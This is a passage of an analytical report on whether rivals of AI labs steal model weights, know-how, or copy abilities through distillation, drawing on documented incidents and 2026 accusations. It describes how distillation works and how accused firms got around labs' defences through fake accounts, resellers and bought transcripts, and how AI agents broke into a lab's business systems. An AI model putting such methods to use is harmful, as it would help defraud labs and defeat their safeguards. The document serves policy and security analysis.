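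Pay is an imperfect measure of what secrets are worth, because a firm that hires a leading researcher also gets their future ideas, attracts other recruits and weakens a competitor. The researcher's skill alone could justify the pay. On the eight-month trend, someone who advanced a firm's methods by 27 days would save it $75 million on a $1 billion training run, which equals one year's pay under a four-year, $300 million package.

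Employees can also know more than their pay suggests. Buck and Anders estimate that an ordinary technical employee at a lab knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. That employee may know the data mixture and the failed experiments as well as a famous colleague does, and would cost far less to hire.

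## What was taken in the incidents on record?

In the best-documented incidents at US AI companies between 2022 and 2026, people gained access to design documents, internal discussions and product code, and there is no sign that any of them obtained weights. This is consistent with rival firms wanting know-how more than weights, but it offers only limited support for that argument, because nobody has shown that an established competitor was behind any of the incidents, and know-how was also easier to reach.

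### Intruders in office software

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. *The New York Times*, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

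OpenAI has not published what the hacker read. A competitor could learn from such a forum which methods were working and where researchers were stuck, though the forum would be a poor substitute for the code.

The second intrusion took place at Anthropic in October 2026. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a now defunct US cost-cutting body, used AI agents to look for a way into Anthropic's systems. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026), which draws on *The Washington Post*, adds that the flaws were in programs for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

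Anthropic confirmed the entry but disputed how serious it was. It said that Cathedral had reached only limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems, and no model weights, source code or customer conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. Abdullahi reports that the exposed data included some customers' contact and account details, and that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its rules for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

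There is no evidence that a competitor commissioned the work, but a competitor could have used the results. Salaries and job offers would show how much it would have to pay to hire a particular researcher. Meeting transcripts might reveal parts of the roadmap, depending on whose meetings they were. Cathedral's test shows how quickly an outsider could reach this information, but not how hard the weights would have been to reach.

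### Ding's theft of Google's computing designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection.

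The pages described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models. They covered the design of its TPU chips and its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. None of the trade secrets in the case were model weights.

Around June 2022, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names as Rongshu. By early 2023 he was setting up his own Chinese company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

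A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved either, as The Standard reports in *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stand. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

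On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports that he was also fined $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding is appealing against his conviction and the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts.

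On 19 October, the US government also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus is a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

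Ding's case is the only one of these incidents in which a court has found that someone stole know-how to build a business. His plan also explains his choice, because he wanted to sell computing infrastructure and the weights of a Google model from 2022 would have been little help with that. But he worked on software for Google's data centres, so the secrets he took were also the ones closest to his job, and nothing in prosecutors' description of the trial record shows that he could have taken weights instead.

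Zhisuan was a new company in China with no large business in the United States to lose, so it was not a legitimate competitor in the sense the argument requires. Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own chips, would have had more use for Google's designs but far more to fear from a lawsuit, and nobody has accused them of any part in the theft.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI security team swept an executive conference room for listening devices and found one hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to the FBI, executives' discussions in the room included unpublished research, product plans, business opportunities and dealings with governments (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). Apart from the research, most of these topics are what makes up a roadmap.

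FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on OpenAI's product team, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The FBI alleges that in late September he used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building, installing and encrypting audio recorders. He also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars, and where executives met each other and outside partners. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras showed him near the conference room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which the FBI says recorded him returning in early October and checking behind the television.

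Alfozan faces a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He is not charged with stealing trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026), and his trial will start in January 2027, according to *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (凤凰网, 2026).

OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. When the FBI announced the arrest, neither the FBI nor OpenAI had found evidence that any recording had left the building.

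The complaint does not say what he meant to do with the recordings. Prosecutors argued that he might flee, alleging that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him for a planned AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a *WIRED* report. His lawyers later told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that he was wrong to assume their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A magistrate judge agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond.

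No rival firm is known to be connected to the recorder. If the allegations are true, somebody took a serious personal risk to hear executives talk, which suggests that he or someone else valued what they said. If it was someone else, that could just as easily be a government, an investor or a future employer as a competing lab.

### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic gave away some of its know-how by accident. On 31 March 2026 it published an update to Claude Code, its coding agent, that included a source map, a file that lets programmers recover the readable original of compressed code. Developers soon copied about half a million lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the release exposed no customer data or credentials. The model weights were never at risk, because Claude Code runs on a customer's computer and calls a model on a remote server.

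The files contained much of the scaffolding around the model: the instructions it receives, the tools it can use, and the way the program manages long tasks. They also contained unfinished features that Anthropic had not announced. A competitor could have learned from them how the product worked and part of what was coming next.

It is hard to tell what competitors learned from the leak. Developers outside Anthropic published analyses and rewritten versions within days, so an engineer at another lab could have picked up the main ideas without opening the leaked files. No competitor has acknowledged using the files, and no public evidence ties an improvement in a rival product to the leak. Coding agents were changing every few weeks anyway, and OpenAI had already published the source code of its own command-line agent, Codex. A cautious company would have told its engineers to stay away from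 the files, since copied code could later turn up in a lawsuit.

### The incidents compared

| Incident | Route | Taken or exposed | Beneficiary | Weights | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2022 to April 2023 | Employee's uploads to a personal account | Over 2,000 pages on chips, networks and supercomputer software | Ding's start-up Zhisuan; he also had talks with Rongshu | None among the secrets in the case | Convictions for theft; appeals under way |
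| OpenAI, early 2023 | Hacker in an internal messaging system | Employees' discussions of AI designs | Unknown; executives suspected a private individual | Not reached | Press report |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Anthropic's own publishing mistake | Source code of Claude Code | Anyone who read it | None | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Recorder in a conference room | Possibly executives' conversations; no known leak | Unknown; prosecutors point to Saudi contacts | No indication, according to OpenAI | Allegations; not-guilty plea |
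| Anthropic, October 2026 | AI agents using flaws in third-party software | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, chat messages, some customer details | None known; Cathedral reported the flaws | Not reached, according to Anthropic | Both sides confirm the entry but dispute its seriousness |

xAI's allegations against its former engineer Xuechen Li fit the same pattern, since they concern source code and training methods. Weights have escaped as well, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, but the known leaks began with copies that a developer had shared with outsiders.

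### Preference or ease of access?

The incidents would look much the same if attackers had no preference and took whatever they could get. A messaging system has to be open to most staff to be useful, hundreds of people may pass through a conference room, and companies connect their sales and personnel software to outside suppliers. Far fewer people need to copy a frontier model's weights.

Weights are also harder to move because the files are so large. At 100 megabits per second, Amazon's 626-gigabyte Ergo would take about 14 hours to upload, and a lab could set an alarm for a transfer that large. A gigabyte of source code would take 80 seconds, and Ding's PDFs would have been smaller than that.

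A rough calculation shows how little the pattern can settle. Four of the cases involve a person who deliberately took or allegedly sought a company's secrets for some use of their own: the 2023 hacker, Ding, Alfozan and Li. Suppose the allegations are true, so that all four went after know-how. Let p be the share of all attempts that aim at know-how, and let e be how many times likelier such an attempt is to succeed and become public than an attempt on weights. The expected share of know-how among known cases is then

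k = pe / (pe + 1 − p)

and the chance that four independent cases all involve know-how is k⁴. The values of p and e below are invented.

| What attackers want | How much easier know-how is (e) | Chance that all four cases involve know-how |
|---|---|---|
| No preference (p = 0.5) | Equally easy (1) | 6% |
| Mostly know-how (p = 0.8) | Equally easy (1) | 41% |
| No preference (p = 0.5) | 8 times | 62% |
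| Mostly know-how (p = 0.8) | 8 times | 88% |
| Mostly weights (p = 0.2) | 8 times | 20% |

The record is evidence against the first case, in which attackers have no preference and weights are just as easy to take as know-how. But a large difference in ease explains the four-out-of-four result at least as well as a strong preference does. Even if most attackers wanted weights, a result like this would happen about one time in five.

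Evidence of what an attacker was looking for is more useful than evidence of what was taken, because it depends less on what was within reach. Ding told investors which technology he meant to copy. If the FBI is right, Alfozan searched for the places where executives met, although his engineering job might have given him easier access to code. Both cases suggest that some thieves want know-how, but neither man is known to have acted for an established competitor, so the cases don't show that rival firms want it too.

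### Cases that nobody has reported

Most of these incidents came to light through luck or carelessness. According to the indictment, Google searched its logs and found Ding's main uploads only after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload. If he had avoided public appearances, the theft might have stayed secret. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion more than a year later, and only because people who knew about it talked to a newspaper. OpenAI had stayed silent because no customer data was involved, and the same reasoning would apply to the theft of a training recipe.

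A competitor that stole weights carefully and used them only for private research might leave even less to find. At a cloud company that already hosted the model, an extra copy might look like routine maintenance. The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence that no competitor has tried this.

Know-how can leak just as quietly, though, when a researcher describes a former employer's method to new colleagues. This is probably far more common than planting recorders. We don't know how many thefts of weights or know-how go undetected, so we can't infer from the missing cases which one competitors prefer to steal.

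The known cases are also weak evidence about organised corporate espionage. Ding acted alone or nearly alone, OpenAI suspected a lone hacker in 2023, and prosecutors have charged only one person over the recorder. In the FBI's photograph, the recorder carries the brand of Seeed Studio, a company that sells electronics to hobbyists, although OpenAI called the device sophisticated. An industrial espionage team at RAND's OC3 level would have more choice about what to take and be less likely to get caught.

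The labs may have better evidence in their records of failed attacks. Before a lab stops an intruder, the intruder has often searched for particular files or tried to enter particular systems. Those attempts show what the intruder wanted, even if it was well protected. If a lab published how many attempts targeted weights and how many targeted know-how, outsiders would learn more than they would from another successful theft from a chat system.

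## Why do some rivals copy a model through its outputs?

A rival firm can copy some of a model's abilities by questioning it, an option left out of the argument, which considers only the theft of a lab's weights or know-how. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. If the accusations are true, these companies wanted the abilities of a competitor's model as well as the knowledge of how to build one. They also had less reason to steal the weights, because they were already getting the model's answers from the owner's servers.

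### How distillation works

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The procedure is much the same when the teacher belongs to someone else:

1. The developer collects prompts that call for the abilities it wants, such as fixing faults in real programs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
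3. It throws out bad answers. It can run code to see whether it works, and check a mathematical result against the known solution.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student reads a prompt x and the teacher's answer, which consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ. The training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, having seen the tokens before it. L falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. If the service also reveals the teacher's own probabilities, the student can learn from the words the teacher nearly chose, but text alone is enough.

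A rival can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to produce scores for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to imitate the teacher's wording.

None of this requires a break-in, since the developer works from text that the service returns to its customers.

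### What the student learns

DeepSeek demonstrated the method in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the trained model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 per cent after reinforcement learning without R1's examples. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and could record its full reasoning, which an outsider rarely sees.

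An older experiment by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, had less encouraging results. They trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters thought about 70 per cent of the models' answers were at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style and little of its knowledge, and they barely improved on standard tests unless the training examples closely covered the task.

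The difference probably comes from the student models and their training data. The Qwen model was larger, already had a lot of mathematical knowledge, and was trained on worked reasoning instead of short answers. Distillation seems better at improving how a capable model uses its existing knowledge than at adding new facts.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Its researchers found that distilling general reasoning can also improve a student in subjects the copied exchanges hardly mention, including biology and hacking. Anthropic published no figures with this claim and has an interest in making distillation look dangerous, but the claim is consistent with DeepSeek's result.

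According to Anthropic, the teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student. The student's developer also learns little about how the lab trained the teacher and has to build its own scaffolding.

### The accusations

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways past OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026, from a Bloomberg story). The same day, Google's threat intelligence group described attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy Google's models, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

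Anthropic published a more detailed account on 23 February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly gained access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers.

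| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
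| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

Some of the increase may reflect better detection. The figures also do not measure training data directly, because Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, payment patterns and other records. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, an update that would have been harder to make with a stolen copy of the weights.

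The September report alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. If so, Moonshot was selling a competitor's model under its own name without having the weights.

The US government took up the complaint in April, when a White House memorandum described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. The memorandum imposed no penalties, but according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to share information with the labs, help them coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

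On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that members of both parties proposed a bill in October for federal guidance on distillation.

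The agencies' advisory needs careful reading. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period. The original R1 and V3 were already out by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but that would not explain how DeepSeek distilled models that had not yet been released. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use.

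### Buying other people's conversations

A lab can get a rival model's answers through intermediaries instead of querying the model itself. Many people use Claude through another company's app or a reseller, and these intermediaries can save the conversations and sell them. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime trained on transcripts from such vendors. It also alleges that MiniMax used a shell company with no visible link to itself to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This would have let MiniMax collect the conversations while its customers paid for them.

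Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that this trade is harder to stop than direct questioning. The original user may be an ordinary customer asking ordinary questions. By the time a rival buys the transcript, the teacher's owner has no unusual traffic to detect.

### The replies, and how much distillation contributed

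DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that R1's base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. Their response addresses the early accusations about R1 but not Anthropic's later ones.

In June, the state-run *Global Times* asked Alibaba about Anthropic's accusation but had received no reply by publication. Its article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Martindale reports that in September China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

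Some American companies also objected to the tone of the campaign. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection. The signatories have their own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to model developers and Hugging Face distributes open-weight models. But they and Tian are right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and the dispute is about the fake accounts and the lack of permission.

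Nobody outside the accused firms has measured how much they gained. A House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to create R1, according to testimony by Mahmood (2026), but that finding does not establish how much DeepSeek benefited. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular lab. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the disclosures do not show how central it is to China's AI sector as a whole.

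The 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment give a rough sense of scale. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number, so they were probably a small part of any model's training. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the 800,000. Even if each finished example took dozens of exchanges, Alibaba would have had enough to affect a model substantially. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the copied material, which only Alibaba could do.

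Test scores do not settle the matter either. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, and K3 outscored Fable in Cloutier and colleagues' tests. A model trained on another model's outputs can outscore it if the developer adds good training of its own, so the result is compatible with both heavy and light use of Fable. Anthropic's September report describes an abandoned attempt by Z.ai to copy Fable, but no attempt by Moonshot.

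### Distillation compared with theft of the weights

| | Stealing the weights | Distilling the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A break-in or an insider, then hardware large enough for the stolen model | Fees for the answers, then training a model of the firm's own |
| Completeness | An exact copy of one model | Some of its abilities, within the limits of the student |
| Models within reach | Any that the lab has stored, including unreleased ones | Only those that outsiders can question |
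| Traceability | An expert with both files can identify the copy | The owner may see the questions in its logs, but the student's weights do not match the teacher's |
| Main legal risk | Trade-secret theft, including criminal charges | Breach of contract, plus fraud if the firm uses false identities or stolen cards |

The fees for querying a model are modest. At the mid-2026 price of Opus 4.8, an exchange with 2,000 tokens each way costs 6 cents. At that rate, 800,000 exchanges cost $48,000, 16 million cost about $1 million, and 151 million cost about $9 million. Long coding tasks could cost several times more, while shared subscriptions would lower the total. Even $50 million would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model from scratch.

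Successfully stealing the weights might still cost less than distillation, since the industrial espionage teams RAND describes have budgets of up to $1 million. Distillation mainly spares a rival the risk of a failed break-in, an insider who talks or a criminal case over the stolen weights.

A student's weights also lack the teacher's fingerprint, because the student's developer starts from different weights and adjusts them to produce similar text. A test that compares weights would link the student only to the model it was built from, unless the student and teacher share an open-weight ancestor.

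### Why breaking the terms of service is different from stealing a secret

When a customer breaks a lab's terms by training a competing model on the lab's outputs, the lab can close the account and sue for breach of contract. To win, it has to prove that the defendant agreed to the terms and that the breach caused a loss. Both are hard to prove when the questions came through a reseller, and a firm that bought transcripts may never have had a contract with the lab.

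A trade-secret claim would offer stronger remedies, but only if the copied information was secret. A lab would struggle to argue that about an answer it sent to a paying customer, and reverse engineering is lawful. The rival also has only evidence of how the weights behave, not the weights themselves.

The lab could counter that fake accounts are an improper means, and that reasoning it hides from customers remains secret. A US appeals court accepted a related idea in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), where a competitor had used software to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that taking so many could still be improper, because together they reproduced part of a secret database. A court might not extend this reasoning to distillation, because a distilled model reproduces abilities rather than a database.

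A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A lab that found a rival running its weights file would not face this legal uncertainty.

### A third target

The accused firms are counterexamples to the claim that a rival seeks only know-how. In February Anthropic found that they concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, abilities that customers pay for. They could use a competitor's answers as training data without learning how the competitor had made its own training data. Step 5 of the argument should therefore include the possibility that a rival pursues a model's abilities through its outputs, as well as know-how through people and documents.

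The copying campaigns offer some support for the claim that rivals copy a model through its outputs instead of stealing its weights because copying is easier. Alibaba is the most useful example because it has more to lose in foreign courts than a small Chinese start-up: its shares trade in New York, and it has customers and assets abroad. Anthropic accuses it of the largest copying campaign, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies accuse it of stealing weights. This is only suggestive, since Alibaba may never have considered theft or had a realistic chance of it.

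In February, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying its models through their outputs, and in the summer it reported far more traffic from both. Exposure evidently did not deter them, perhaps because they had lost only some replaceable accounts. They might fear being accused of stealing weights more, but their conduct gives no direct evidence of that.

Rivals can use distillation instead of theft only while they can buy access to the model and its answers are useful for training. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which was not available to the general public. It has begun summarising Claude's reasoning and asking suspicious customers to prove their identity. Each such measure makes distillation less useful to rivals, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive to a firm that cannot build an equivalent model itself.

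## When would a rival firm take the weights after all?

A rival firm might take the weights if it has little to fear from exposure, or if the model isn't for sale and a copy would greatly speed up the firm's own research. Six cases meet one or both conditions. On plausible numbers, a listed US firm would still prefer know-how to a copy of any model already on sale, but a firm beyond the reach of US courts might prefer the copy. Either firm could decide to steal an unreleased model if it were powerful enough.

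### Firms beyond the reach of US courts

The third premise, that recognition would be costly, fails for a firm in a *permissive jurisdiction*, a country where a foreign lab has little practical chance of enforcing its rights against a local firm. Such a firm could sell a stolen model at home even after the owner proved the copying. A US court can order the firm to pay damages, but the owner then has to find the firm's assets in a country that will enforce the order. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* points out that lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the thief is overseas.

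A foreign AI company that promoted a stolen model to American developers could owe US damages even on its sales in Brazil or Indonesia. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, used Motorola's secrets to sell radios that worked just like Motorola's, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024). Much of this happened outside the United States, but Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. Maslon's *Court Ruling Extends Reach of the DTSA* explains that the appeals court counted the marketing as misappropriation on US soil and allowed damages on the worldwide sales that the marketing had helped. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Rejects Request to Review the Extraterritorial Reach* reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in February 2025.

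Hytera will pay roughly $600 million in the civil case, plus a $50 million criminal fine (Bott, 2026, *Hytera Fined $50M For Stealing Motorola Trade Secrets*). The plea agreement capped the criminal fine at $60 million, although sentencing guidelines suggested $454 million to $908 million (Critical Comms, *Hytera pleads guilty to conspiring to steal tech from Motorola*).

The penalties also came late. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the Justice Department as saying that Hytera began obtaining the secrets in 2006 and competed with the stolen technology through 2020. Motorola did not sue until 2017. Hytera has survived, and Shao reports in *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case* that the company says its operations are recovering as it expands in Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America. Motorola has accused it of continuing to use the secrets.

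The US government can also impose sanctions without waiting for a lawsuit. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, covers foreign people and firms behind significant thefts of trade secrets that seriously threaten US security or the economy. JD Supra explains that once the president identifies an offender, the act requires five penalties from a list. The government first used it on 24 February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions* warns that it is not yet clear how broadly officials will interpret a "significant threat". Losing access to US banks and investors would badly hurt a company like Alibaba, but would matter much less to a firm that sold only at home.

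Export controls work more indirectly. The Commerce Department can put a firm on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending it American technology without a licence. A listed firm may struggle to get enough chips to run a stolen model, but it would still have the weights. The department listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, and the company was still releasing competitive models a year later.

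A firm's desire for foreign investors and customers may deter it from stealing weights more than any of these measures do. If it wants to sell shares abroad, it has to tell investors about serious legal risks. A German manufacturer may also hesitate to build a product on a model that a court could order off the market.

### Private use of a model already on sale

The second premise, that the owner would recognise its model, applies when a rival deploys the model publicly. If the rival ran the copy only for its own staff, the owner would have nothing to test. The rival's engineers could still use the model to write code, analyse experiments and grade training data.

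If the model is already on sale, the firm could buy most of this help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices. A rival with 500 researchers using agents at that rate would spend $1.2 million a working day, or about $100 million over four months. By stealing the weights, the firm would avoid these fees, but it would have to supply the hardware.

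Having its own copy would also let the firm keep its research code off a competitor's servers and ignore terms that forbid customers from building competing models. Open-weight models offer much the same privacy without a crime, so a stolen copy would be worth taking only for its lead of a few months over the best of them.

### Unreleased models that speed up research

A rival has more reason to steal an unreleased model, because it can't rent, license or question it. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a thief who waits for a model's release before stealing it will always be a follower. Their example is an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in mathematics by August 2025 but was still months from release. They expect labs to hold back models that are good at AI research, since selling them would help competitors catch up.

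The fourth premise, that know-how is worth more than a copy, can fail here as well. Banerjee imagines a thief taking a future GPT-8 that makes AI research five times as fast. How much the thief gains depends on the tools it already has. If those tools multiply its research speed by b, the stolen model multiplies it by s, and the thief uses the model for T months, then

extra research = T × (s/b − 1) months

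measured at the thief's existing pace. Suppose existing tools make research 1.5 times as fast. Six months with a fivefold model would then give the thief 14 extra months of research, while six months with a twofold model would give it only two.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some evidence of how near such a model is. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without human help, finished 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46 per cent by October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

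Asked hypothetically what they would sacrifice to keep their agents, researchers in the same research gave a median answer of 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its staff. If a team with agents and 70 per cent of its compute is as good as a team with all its compute and no agents, having agents is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.4. The same reasoning gives about 1.7 for staff. Neither number measures the speed of research directly, but both are far below five. They also come from comparing frontier agents with no agents, whereas a rival would already have good ones. Public evidence from late 2026 therefore doesn't show that Banerjee's model exists, although the success rates were rising quickly and labs' best internal models may be stronger.

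### A stolen model as a private teacher

A firm could also use the stolen model to train its own and sell only the new model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls this "take and transfer". It describes Chinese companies distilling an unreleased American model into smaller ones, which would need fewer of the chips that export controls restrict and could undercut American companies on price. The second premise wouldn't apply in this case, because the new model's weights wouldn't match the stolen model's, and the firm would query its own copy, so the queries wouldn't appear in the owner's logs.

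If a teacher model is already on sale, a firm gains little by stealing it before training its own model on the teacher's answers, because it can buy those answers cheaply. With a stolen copy, the firm would also get the model's hidden reasoning and the probability of every token, and it wouldn't risk account bans. If the teacher is unreleased, stealing it may be the only way to learn from it.

This use would also take little hardware. A single server producing 5,000 tokens a second could generate 800,000 worked examples, as many as DeepSeek used in its distillation experiment, in about 19 days if each were 10,000 tokens long. The firm could then delete the stolen file. The engineers training the student might still ask where so many excellent examples had come from, and the examples would be evidence in a lawsuit. But the owner would need a reason to suspect the firm before suing, and a competitor's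 release of a good new model is weak grounds for suspicion.

### Small and failing firms

The third premise holds only if the thief has something to lose. A start-up with two months of cash left can't pay a $400 million judgment, and its shareholders usually don't have to. The founders may see a choice between certain failure and the gamble of stealing the weights. The fourth premise fails for them too, because a training recipe would do little for a firm that can't afford the training run.

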